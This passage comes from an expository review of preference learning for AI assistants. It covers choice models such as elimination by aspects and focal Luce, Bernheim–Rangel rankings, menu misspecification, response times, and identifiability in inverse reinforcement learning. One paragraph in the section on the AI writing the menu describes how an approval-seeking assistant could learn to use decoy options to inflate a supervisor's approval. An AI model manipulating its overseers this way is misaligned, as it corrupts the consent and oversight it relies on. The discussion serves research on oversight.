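**Shared aspects.** The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in *Elimination by aspects* (1972) that people choose by ruling options out. A person picks an aspect, such as a sea view, with probability proportional to its weight. She discards every option without that aspect and repeats the process until one option is left:

P(A, x) = Σ w(a) P(Aₐ, x) / Σ w(b)

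The upper sum covers the aspects a that x has but some other option in A lacks. Aₐ is the set of options in A that have a. The lower sum covers every aspect b that some but not all options in A have.

If two buses share all their aspects, adding the second doesn't affect how often she drives. The formula can also measure partial overlap. Suppose the right-hand paths in Bobu and colleagues' experiment share one set of aspects and each also has some of its own. Then the fall from 47.5 to 41 percent implies that the shared aspects make up about 85 percent of each path's weight.

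If the analyst knows which options have which aspects, and the menus vary enough, the analyst can infer the relative weights from the choices. But an aspect that every option on a menu shares has no effect on the choice. If all the hotels on Alice's page are by the sea, the analyst cannot learn from her choices among them how much she values being by the sea, so "no booking" must again be on the menu. Elimination by aspects is a special case of random utility, so it can explain the effect of duplicates but not of decoys.

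*Categorize and randomize* (2024) develops a related model in which a person first chooses a category and then an item within it. Its conditions let an analyst infer her categories from how often she chooses each item. If she treats all the "proceed" buttons as one category, the assistant should learn the value of proceeding from her choice between categories.

**An order of perception.** Echenique and colleagues assume that a person considers options in a fixed order, perhaps from most to least familiar. When she reaches an option, she either takes it, with its Luce probability, or moves on. If no two options have the same priority,

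P(A, x) = μ(A, x) × Π (1 − μ(A, y)), where μ(A, x) = v(x) / (v₀(A) + Σ v(z))

The product covers the options she considers before x, the sum covers every option z in A, and v₀(A) is the appeal of choosing nothing.

Suppose Alice considers a familiar hotel x, with v = 3, before hotel y, with v = 1, and choosing nothing has no appeal. She books x 75 percent of the time and y 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent, of the time. Adding hotel z, also with v = 1, at the end of her order lowers x's share to 60 percent and raises y's to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. The new hotel makes her less likely to stop at x, so she reaches y more often.

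An analyst can therefore infer the priority order from how adding an option changes the ratio of two existing options' choice probabilities. The option that loses proportionally more has higher priority. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices identify both the order and v (up to a common factor), but this result requires an unlimited supply of options.

In this model, a Luce learner could also misjudge the shutdown baseline. On the page with two hotels, Alice leaves without booking 19 percent of the time, because she sometimes reaches the end of the list without choosing. Leaving is three times as common as booking y, so a Luce learner would conclude that leaving is worth 1.10β more to her than booking y, even though leaving has no appeal in the model.

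**Focal options.** Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2019), in *The Focal Luce Model*, divide each menu into focal options, which stand out, and the rest. Every focal option gets the same proportional boost:

P(A, x) ∝ v(x) × (1 + δ(A)) if x is focal, and P(A, x) ∝ v(x) otherwise

If the two options in a pair are equally focal, choices from pairs reveal v. The way choices change in larger menus then reveals which options are focal and how large the boost is. For the cameras, the even split in the pair means the $170 and $240 models have equal utility. If the $240 model is the only focal one in the larger menu, its boost is 57/22, or about 2.6. Kovach and Tserenjigmid also prove a version of this result that does not rely on pairs, provided every two options are equally focal in enough menus.

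The assumption about pairs is convenient for an assistant, because a proposal with one "proceed" button and one "stop" button is a pair. The assumption would fail if one of the buttons were a default that people tend to stick with. Kovach and Tserenjigmid give an example in which the share of shoppers who walk away from a jam display rises from 26 to 40 percent as the number of jams rises from 6 to 24. A Luce learner would infer that shoppers value walking away 0.75β more than a typical jam in the small display and 2.77β more in the large one. Their model can fit both figures with walking away worth exactly as much as a jam, if walking away is focal and the boost it gets from being focal grows with the number of jams.

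*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) takes a similar approach when the observer can see what makes an option stand out, such as a "recommended" badge. An option has weight u normally and u + v with the badge. Suppose Alice picks y once for every three times she picks x when neither has a badge, and twice for every three times when only y has one. Then half of y's weight with the badge comes from the badge. Bansal notes that when the observer knows a person's reference option, such as the car she already owns, methods from earlier work on limited attention can recover her whole ranking, but the observer then needs separate choice data for each possible reference option.

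Even when a model separates the boost from the value, whether the boost should count is still an open question. Kovach and Tserenjigmid point out that an option might become focal because of news that it is healthy. A shopper might likewise learn something about the brand from seeing a second Panasonic on the shelf. An assistant that ignores every context effect is making a normative assumption, and it will sometimes discard what the shopper has learned from the options offered.

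### Keeping only the comparisons that no menu reverses

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a way to rank options without modeling context effects. It ranks x above y, written x P* y, only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the options are presented. If her choices conflict, it leaves the two options unranked.

To apply the rule, an analyst has to separate features of the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, such as the default or the time of the decision. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. A car's color would, so it belongs to the option, but the time at which the person chooses is a fact about her decision, so it is ancillary. This test suits an AI assistant well, since the assistant also makes decisions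 on someone else's behalf.

P* cannot form a cycle. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, Alice could not choose anything from a menu of all three. An assistant can therefore always find an option on a finite menu that no other option beats. But P* can leave two options unranked even when a third ranks between them. Suppose Alice picks the central hotel over the airport hotel, the airport hotel over the hostel, and the hostel over the central hotel when offered only those pairs, but picks the central hotel when offered all three. The central hotel then ranks above the airport hotel, and the airport hotel above the hostel, but the central hotel and the hostel are unranked.

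For a decision to defer, the comparison with shutdown matters most.

| Ranking | What the assistant can conclude |
|---|---|
| Action P* shutdown | Acting would not overrule any choice she has made |
| Shutdown P* action | It should not act |
| Neither | Her answer may depend on how it asks |

Like any ranking, P* leaves out the sizes of the gaps, so it is not enough to calculate Δ for an imperfect judge.

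If choices are noisy in the way Luce's rule describes, a person picks each option some of the time, so P* would rank nothing. A designer could replace "never" with "less often" in the definition of P*. With Simonson and Tversky's data, the revised P* would rank the better-value Panasonic above the decoy, the other Panasonic. It would not rank the better-value Panasonic against the Emerson, because adding the decoy changed which of those two people chose more often.

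Consistent mistakes are a deeper problem. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice, but an assistant may need to overrule some. If Alice always misreads the central hotel's price, she makes the same mistake whatever else is offered, and P* treats it as a preference. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative situations, but identifying those situations requires judgments that cannot be derived from her choices.

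### When the AI has the wrong menu in mind

All these methods assume that the AI knows what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

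One study simulated people who demonstrated paths through grids containing lava, and robots that inferred from those paths what the people valued. It classified each robot's errors by how the options it assumed the person had differed from the real ones, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. Regret is the reward a robot loses compared with one that knows the real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

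| Robot's assumed menu | Was the best option open to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the real and assumed menus turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either menu and each pair of menus is as likely as the same pair with the real and assumed menus swapped.

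The last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7, about 15 times the largest regret in the row above. A person with only bad paths available picks the least bad one. If the robot's list contains that path and several better ones, but not the path she rejected, her choice looks like the worst available. The robot then infers that she prefers long paths through lava, when she actually prefers short paths that avoid it.

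Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume a large menu, which makes this last error less likely. That is reasonable when the alternative is leaving out options the person had, but assuming too large a menu can also cause errors, as it did for the peanut robot. The same thing happened in another of their simulations, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and its regret was 0.67. Most of the menus in the main experiment were random, so the averages do not show how often each error would occur with real people.

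The same error can make consent look stronger than it is. Suppose an assistant thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice, and β is 5. She clicks "proceed". If the assistant believes she could have clicked "stop", it becomes 88 percent sure that the action is good. But suppose her screen showed only "proceed now" and "proceed later", and the action was worth the same to her at either time. Then her click is no evidence that the action is better than stopping, and the probability should have stayed at 50 percent.

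### When the AI writes the menu

An assistant often decides which options a person sees, so it can influence the answers it learns from. In the microwave experiment, the decoy multiplied the odds of choosing the better-value Panasonic over the Emerson by about 2.9. If adding a worse version of a booking had the same effect on Alice's choice between booking and stopping, it would raise her approval from 40 to 66 percent. A Luce learner would then estimate the booking's value as 0.67β instead of −0.41β. An assistant that learned to seek approval could start using decoys without having any representation of deception.

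Menus can mislead the assistant even when they don't affect what the person chooses. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes a delivery app whose users are half sushi lovers and half pizza lovers. The app adds an expensive sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, to the feeds of 90 percent of the sushi lovers and 10 percent of the pizza lovers. The original sushi restaurant gets 10 percent of the orders placed by users with the old feed and 90 percent of those placed by users with the new one. Adding the restaurant changes nobody's order, but the difference looks like a very large decoy effect.

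Wang proves that when menus can depend on tastes in this way, a population of perfectly rational people could produce any choice data. Tests of random utility then no longer work, because they assume that the same mix of people sees every menu. But the data can still narrow down what people want if the analyst also records how often each menu appears. In the example, each feed goes to half of the users, so half of all users order from the original sushi restaurant and half from the pizzeria. If everyone saw the old feed, the sushi restaurant's share would be exactly 50 percent. If everyone saw the new feed, it would be between 45 and 50 percent, because the 5 percent of all users who ordered sushi from the old feed might have preferred the new restaurant.

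Wang also shows that comparing several markets can identify the exact shares, if tastes differ enough between them and the app assigns menus by the same rule everywhere. That rule must depend on a person's tastes only through the option the app expects her to choose from the menu. An assistant that serves only Alice has no other markets to compare, but it can record every menu it shows her and why it chose that menu.

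## Data that can replace an assumption about noise

The methods so far use only the options a person had and which ones she chose. Choices alone cannot separate her values from her mistakes, so each method had to assume something about her noise. An assistant could also record how long she took to decide, what odds she faced, what turned out to be true, or how she does on tasks where the goal is already known. Using these data still requires assumptions, but they are often easier to check.

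### How long she takes to decide

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, perhaps because the brain needs more time to tell similar values apart. Psychologists find the same pattern when people judge which of two numbers is larger.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, use this regularity to infer preferences without assuming any particular distribution of noise. In their model, each time Alice compares x with y she feels a utility difference v, which varies randomly around the true gap u(x) − u(y). She picks x if v is positive and y if it is negative, and the larger the difference, the faster she decides. Let p be the probability that she picks x, and let Fₓ(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of her x choices and y choices that take at most time t. Their theorem states that x is at least as good as y if

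p × Fₓ(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) for every t

In other words, whatever time limit we set, she picks x within it at least as often as y. The proof has three steps.

1. She picks x within time t when v is above some level s, and picks y within time t when v is below −s.
2. The condition therefore means that Pr(v > s) is at least Pr(v < −s) for every positive s.
3. The average of v equals the sum (strictly, the integral) of Pr(v > s) − Pr(v < −s) over all positive s, so it cannot be negative.

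Suppose an assistant makes 100 similar proposals and Alice approves 60 of them. The table shows two ways her answers might be spread over time.

| Answers given within | Approvals, case 1 | Refusals, case 1 | Approvals, case 2 | Refusals, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 seconds | 50 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In case 1, approvals outnumber refusals at every time limit, so going ahead is better for her on average than stopping. In case 2, her refusals are mostly fast and her approvals mostly slow, and the theorem doesn't determine which option is better. If fast, medium and slow answers reflect differences in value of 10, 5 and 2, the proposals are worth −1.2 on average, even though she approves most of them. If the differences are 3, 2.5 and 2, the average is 0.2.

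This caution has no drawback when the noise is symmetric, as it is in the logit and Gaussian models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the condition then recovers every preference between options a person has compared. When the noise is not symmetric, the condition avoids a mistake. In one of their examples, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses a gamble 40 percent of the time, although its average utility is slightly higher than the safe option's. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the safe option, while her response times would not support any conclusion.

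If the noise has the same symmetric shape in every comparison, response times can also predict choices that a person has never faced. In an earlier example, Alice approved one action 90 percent of the time and another 99 percent of the time, and four noise models gave probabilities from 59 to 99 percent that she would pick the second over the first. Let θ be the time within which she makes about 56 percent, or 1/(2 × 0.9), of her approvals of the first action. The probability that she would pick the second is then 0.99 times the share of her approvals of the second that take at most θ. A share of 93 percent gives a probability of 92 percent, which matches logit noise, and a share of 86 percent gives 85 percent, which matches Gaussian noise.

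### Separating the gap from the noise

A more specific model also recovers the sizes of the gaps. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up in favor of the better option at a rate equal to the utility gap r, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold a for one option or −a for the other. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

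Pr(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ar)) and average time = a × tanh(ar)/r

The first is Luce's rule with β = 1/(2a). A careful person has a high threshold, so she decides slowly and makes few mistakes.

An assistant using Luce's rule alone could not distinguish Alice's hurried hotel bookings, with β = 20, from her careful flight bookings, with β = 5. Her choices split 75 to 25 in both cases, although the gap in value between the hotels was four times the gap between the flights. In the drift-diffusion model, she would take 16 times as long on average to choose a flight. When two choices have the same split in this model, the gap is proportional to one over the square root of the average time, so an assistant that timed her would get the ratio of the two gaps right.

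Timing also helps when mistakes are too rare to count. If Alice's threshold stays the same, her average time is about a third shorter when the gap produces one mistake in 1,000 choices than when it produces one in 100. A hundred timed choices would usually be enough to tell these gaps apart, even if she made no mistakes.

These calculations assume that the evidence is equally noisy on her phone and at her desk, and that the assistant can subtract the time she spends reading and clicking. They also don't determine whether the noise comes from changes in her taste or from her mistakes. In case 1 of the table, with differences of 10, 5 and 2, acting is worth 2.7 on average. If the differences are changes in taste, asking is worth 4.2 and Δ is 1.5. If every proposal is worth 2.7 and her refusals are mistakes, asking is worth 1.62 and Δ is −1.08.

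Response speed can badly mislead an assistant if the person isn't paying attention. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it answers quickly, and an assistant using any of these models would mistake her speed for strong approval.

### Response times in AI training

Sawarni and colleagues prove that when a reward model learns only from choices, its error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, because a large gap between two rewards makes the choice almost certain and therefore uninformative. When the model also learns from response times, the error grows much more slowly. Their method beat choice-only training on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times.

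In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make the weaker assumption that faster answers from the same rater tend to reflect stronger preferences, and they train the reward model to reproduce that order of strength. With simulated response times, their method needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match ordinary training. It did not work with real times from MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 crowdworkers about chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times were uninformative because the raters also had to grade and justify their judgments.

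Agreement among the four raters who judged each pair was more useful than speed. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement instead, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement is an imperfect measure of strength, as the earlier spelling-error example shows.

Response times could also help with mixed groups of raters, where choices alone can hide a minority with a lot at stake. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a voter's utility gap from a timed vote. These estimates are correct on average, so averaging them gives the average utility of the whole group, even if every voter is anonymous and votes only once. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students gained 20 from the information and everyone else lost 1. With a threshold of 1, the low-income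 students would vote about 15 times as fast as the others.

The method requires all raters to have the same threshold. If some are more careful than others, their slowness will look like indifference. On real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, the inferred preferences had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. Choices alone gave about 0.993, so there was little room for improvement in this case. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that a reward model given only a new person's choices cannot always adapt to her, but one also given her response times can if she follows the drift-diffusion model.

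### Decisions under known odds

A choice between a gamble and a sure outcome shows the relative size of the gaps in value between options, without counting mistakes. In the earlier lottery example, if Alice is indifferent between the airport hotel and a 40 percent chance of the central hotel, then the value she places on the airport hotel is 40 percent of the way from no booking to the central hotel. The odds provide the scale that noise provides under Luce's rule.

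*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that everyday decisions can also replace an assumption about noise if the person was unsure of the right answer when she made them. For example, people would disagree about whether to quarantine a traveler who has symptoms but hasn't been tested, so a person's decision reveals something about how she weighs freedom against public health. It would reveal nothing about this if a perfectly accurate test had come back negative, because nobody would quarantine the traveler.

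In this model, a person chooses whether to act, and acting turns out to be either right or wrong. Let c be the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly failing to act. Someone who minimizes her expected loss acts whenever the probability that acting is right is at least c.

In the example of the assistant that proposes to delete old files, the user gains 10 when a useless file is deleted and loses L when a file she needs is deleted. She will therefore delete a file herself if she thinks the probability that it is useless is at least c = L/(10 + L), which is 33 percent when L is 5 and 83 percent when L is 50. In the earlier calculation, the assistant should act when L is 5 and ask when it is 50. If the user only ever saw files that were obviously useless or obviously needed, her decisions would be the same for both values of L. Laidlaw and Russell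 prove that no method can learn c from decisions like these, however many there are.

In this example Δ changes sign when L is 10, which corresponds to a c of 50 percent. The assistant therefore needs to know little more than whether she would delete a file that is equally likely to be useless or needed. (Δ turns negative again when L is above 810, because her occasional wrong approvals then make asking worse than leaving the files alone.)

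To learn c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (ε × d)

decisions, where d measures how common decisions close to her threshold are. If the probabilities she faces are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If close decisions are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. Even then, if c is 83 percent, the assistant would know only that L is between about 36 and 76.

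The method can also handle some systematic mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency room doctor who considers only a patient's blood pressure and heart rate. An analyst who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two facts alone and see at what probability the doctor's decisions change. If the analyst doesn't know which facts the doctor uses, learning c requires many more decisions and a further technical condition.

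All of this assumes that the person prefers right decisions to wrong ones, which rules out the reversed explanation of her behavior from the start. It also assumes that she maximizes expected utility, which Kashaev and colleagues' lottery experiment gives reason to doubt, and that the analyst knows the odds as she sees them. If the user with an L of 50 thinks harm is twice as likely as it is, she will stop deleting files when the true risk is 8 percent instead of 17, and the assistant will infer an L of 110.

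### Choices matched with what was true

Ordinary choice data show how often a person approves proposals but not which proposals deserved approval. State-dependent choice data record how often she makes each choice in each true state of the world. The table compares two users who each approve 82 percent of proposed deletions. As before, 90 percent of the proposed deletions are harmless and worth 10 to the user, and the rest are harmful and worth −50.

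| User | Approves harmless deletions | Approves harmful deletions | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Inattentive | 82% | 82% | −0.72 |

The assistant can't tell these users apart by their overall approval rates, but it easily can once it knows which deletions were harmful. If it also knows what the outcomes are worth to a user, it can calculate Δ by adding up those values, without a noise model.

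That second condition is demanding. According to *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018), the economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin assume that the analyst already knows the person's tastes, while Caplin and Mark Dean use state-dependent data to study how people acquire information.

An analyst who does not know the attentive user's tastes could assume that she makes the best use of whatever she notices. Out of 100 proposals, she refuses 9 harmless deletions and 9 harmful ones, and approves 81 harmless deletions and 1 harmful one. Refusing those 18 makes sense only if L is at least 10, and approving the other 82 makes sense only if L is at most 810. The analyst can therefore separate the user's inattention from her preferences, attributing the 9 harmless refusals to what she failed to notice while still putting limits on L.

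These limits are the same as the values of L at which Δ changes sign. This is because asking is at least as good as acting if approving everything she refuses would not help her, and at least as good as shutting down if refusing everything she approves would not help her. An assistant that assumes she uses her information well therefore assumes that Δ is not negative, so it needs evidence about L from another source, such as her decisions under known odds.

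Economists call this assumption NIAS, for "no improving action switches". Caplin and Dean combine it with a second condition, NIAC, which compares a person's attention across several decisions. They assume that her utility function is the same in every decision, as *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) notes.

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* points out that a noisy signal of the truth can be enough if its error rates are known and do not depend on the menu. For example, the analyst could correct for the errors in an audit that mislabels 5 percent of files, but not in one that is right only half the time.

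### Tasks whose reward is already known

If an assistant knows what Alice is trying to achieve on some tasks, it can learn how she errs on them and apply that to other tasks. For example, if she picks the better of two options 73 percent of the time when it is worth $5 more to her, her noise level β under Luce's rule is $5. If she splits her choices between two hotels 75 to 25, the assistant would use that β to infer that she values one about $5.50 more than the other. But if she is four times as noisy when she books hotels, the difference is about $22.

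Shah and colleagues tried this with their simulated agents. A neural network learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards how each kind of agent planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a planner could earn using the rewards inferred by this method and by four alternatives, two of them described earlier.

| What the learner started with | Share of maximum reward |
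|---|---|
| Known rewards on some tasks | 89.5% |
| Assumption that agents are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Fixed model of Boltzmann-rational agents | 79.7% |
| Fixed model of optimal agents | 67.0% |
| Neither known rewards nor a fixed or near-optimal model | 2.6% |

Using the known rewards instead of assuming that the agents were near-optimal improved the result by only 3 points, probably because that assumption was roughly right for most of them.

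Using a neural network as the model of planning also reduced performance when the agent really was optimal. The network that had learned from known rewards achieved 86.9 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 98.1 percent for an exact planning formula. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. But the formula did well only when its assumption was close to the truth. It achieved 71.9 percent on average over all the agents, and 8.7 percent for an agent that followed Luce's rule.

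The approach also assumes that people plan the same way on similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits for different kinds of problems.

### What supervisors of an AI could provide

Response times are the easiest of these data to collect. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues report that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include them, though MultiPref is an exception. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) notes that researchers can often recover them from time stamps that experiments already record. Raters would need a simple task with one click per judgment, and the assistant would need a way to recognize supervisors who don't read the proposals.

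Developers can also ask the same person the same question twice to separate her inconsistency from her disagreement with others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the two judgments independent, that rate would mean each person picks her usual favorite about 80 percent of the time.

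Known odds are harder to provide. An assistant could state each proposal's probability of harm, but the probabilities would have to be accurate and the supervisor would have to believe them. The assistant would also need to propose some actions close to her threshold.

Audits can reveal the true state when the outcome is easy to check, such as whether someone later needed a deleted file. Refusals are harder to audit because nobody finds out how a refused booking would have gone. If the assistant learns only from the proposals a person approves, it sees the harm that person failed to catch without seeing any of the harm their refusals prevented.

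Developers can avoid this problem by mixing test proposals of known value in with the real ones. The tests measure the supervisor's approval curve directly, as long as she can't tell them from the real proposals and both are equally hard to judge. They may also make her more careful. In the earlier model, where attention takes effort, a supervisor who expected 90 percent of proposals to be good approved everything. If developers add one bad test for every eight real proposals, the share of good ones falls to 80 percent, and once she expects this, she refuses 47 percent of the bad ones. Her measured error rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

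## How errors in the human model distort inferred values

Response times, known odds and test proposals can all improve an AI's model of a person's mistakes, but no such model will be perfect. So we need to know how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred values. Researchers have studied this mainly for sequences of actions, in which each choice affects what the person can do next.

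### Values inferred from sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's values from what she does over time. It describes her world as a set of states, with known probabilities T(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) gives the immediate value of each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. Her policy P(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s.

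Luce's rule carries over to sequences if we replace the utility of an option with Q(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists Boltzmann rationality as one of the three most common models in the field. The others are perfect optimality and maximum causal entropy, in which the person maximizes total reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

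Suppose a hotel offers Alice an upgrade now and will bill her for it later. In units of her noise, the upgrade is worth a to her, paying the bill is worth b (usually negative), and refusing is worth zero. She discounts the later bill by a factor γ, so accepting is worth a + γb. If she accepts 73 percent of the time, a + γb = 1. With γ = 0.9, she would make the same choices whether she mildly liked the upgrade and didn't mind the bill (a = 1, b = 0) or loved the upgrade and hated the bill (a = 10, b = −10).

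### What the right model can identify

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They use the maximum causal entropy model and assume that the observer knows the policy, the noise scale, the discount factor and the transition probabilities exactly. The rewards that fit are then

r(s, a) = β ln P(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

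where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 3 independent probabilities per state, or 30 in total, which leaves one free number for each state. Cao and colleagues note that many methods hide the problem by tacitly treating the person as if she cared only about immediate rewards. In the upgrade example, this would mean choosing a = 1 and b = 0.

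A second environment can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the hotel delays the bill, so the discount factor falls to 0.5. If a = 1 and b = 0, accepting is still worth 1 and Alice still accepts 73 percent of the time. If a = 10 and b = −10, accepting is worth 5 and she accepts 99 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, identify the whole reward function up to an added constant if the environments differ enough. This fails when some change to the reward would leave her behavior the same in both environments, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

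Environments that differ only slightly are enough to tell the two explanations apart in theory, but not in practice. If the second discount factor were 0.91, the explanations would predict acceptance rates of 73 and 71 percent, so a small error in estimating those rates could make a person who hates the bill look like one who doesn't mind it.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that one environment can also be enough to infer a person's rewards if the task lasts a fixed number of steps and the rewards stay the same. At the last step she has no future to consider, so her choice reflects only immediate rewards, and her earlier choices then show how she values later states. Their result requires that she can reach every state in the same number of steps. If she alternates between home and the office on a fixed schedule, for example, her choices cannot show which place she values more, because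 she can't spend more time in either. The result covers environments without chance, and Cao and colleagues extend it to uncertain ones.

As with single choices, the added constant can be found only if shutdown is one of the person's options and she sometimes chooses it.

For some purposes, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and others proved in 2022 that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change:

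- **Potential shaping** moves reward between steps, as when the upgrade becomes worth 9 more and the bill 10 less.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average.

Neither change affects how the person would rank any two policies in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these changes and multiplication by a positive number. With the right model, an assistant can therefore learn enough to decide whether to accept the same upgrade on the same terms. But if the hotel started billing at once, the upgrade would be worth 1 under the first explanation and 0 under the second.

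### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how a slightly wrong model of the person affects the inferred reward. The learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model gives it. If Alice accepts 75 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.13 for a model that predicts 50 percent and 0.006 for one that predicts 70 percent.

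In any task with a continuous range of actions, a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible true policy that is as close to the model as we like but has very different reward parameters from the inferred ones. Each observed action is also the most likely one under that policy.

In a simplified version of their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low settings are better for her. A robot sees her choose a setting near 1 and infers that she likes high settings. In fact she likes low ones, but anyone with her tastes overrates, by a factor of a billion, a tiny band of settings around the one the robot saw. The band is so narrow that she almost never chooses a setting in it, so the robot's model predicts her behavior almost perfectly, failing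 only on the one action the robot saw.

The printed theorem states that the squared error in θ can always exceed half of its largest possible value. The proof supports only a quarter, because the estimate might be in the middle of the range. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25. In the dial example, though, the error is almost as large as the range allows.

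Hong and colleagues do not expect this to happen in practice. The construction places the person's bias exactly where the data are, and a typical sample of her behavior would not include such an action.

### When a small error stays small

The positive result requires the policies to be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downward everywhere with a curvature of at least some positive number c, so it can have only one peak.

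Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never cause her to switch to vanilla. They also give a case where the condition fails. Someone moves through a small grid, and the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person go up must choose between two separate ranges of θ, and a slight error in the model could shift the best fit from one to the other.

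Under strong log-concavity, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the divergence D between the true and assumed policies:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* is the true parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. With unlimited data, a short argument gives this bound.

1. The learner picks the θ̃ that maximizes the average log probability its model gives to her actions.
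2. No model can achieve a higher average than her true policy does. The fit at θ̃ can therefore beat the fit at θ* by at most D.
3. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers the average by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This amount cannot exceed D, which gives the bound.

This argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, and a designer can check that. Hong and colleagues also require the person's true policy to be log-concave, which nobody can check directly.

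The bound can still be loose. For a logit choice between two options, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the model allows, where p is the probability of accepting. Suppose an offer's true value to Alice is 0.85, in units of noise. A logit model predicts that she will accept it 70 percent of the time, but she accepts 75 percent. The learner then infers a value of 1.10, for a squared error of 0.06.

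| Highest acceptance rate the model allows | c | Bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 12 |

A model that allows near-certain choices therefore gives a much weaker guarantee, for the same reason that rare mistakes provide little information about how much more a person values one option than another.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person discounts the future with a factor γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

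2|A|R|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With 5 actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. In the grids they used for their experiments, the squared error could never exceed 9, so the formula shows that the error shrinks with the bias but says little about its size.

### Tests in grids, a lander game and human data

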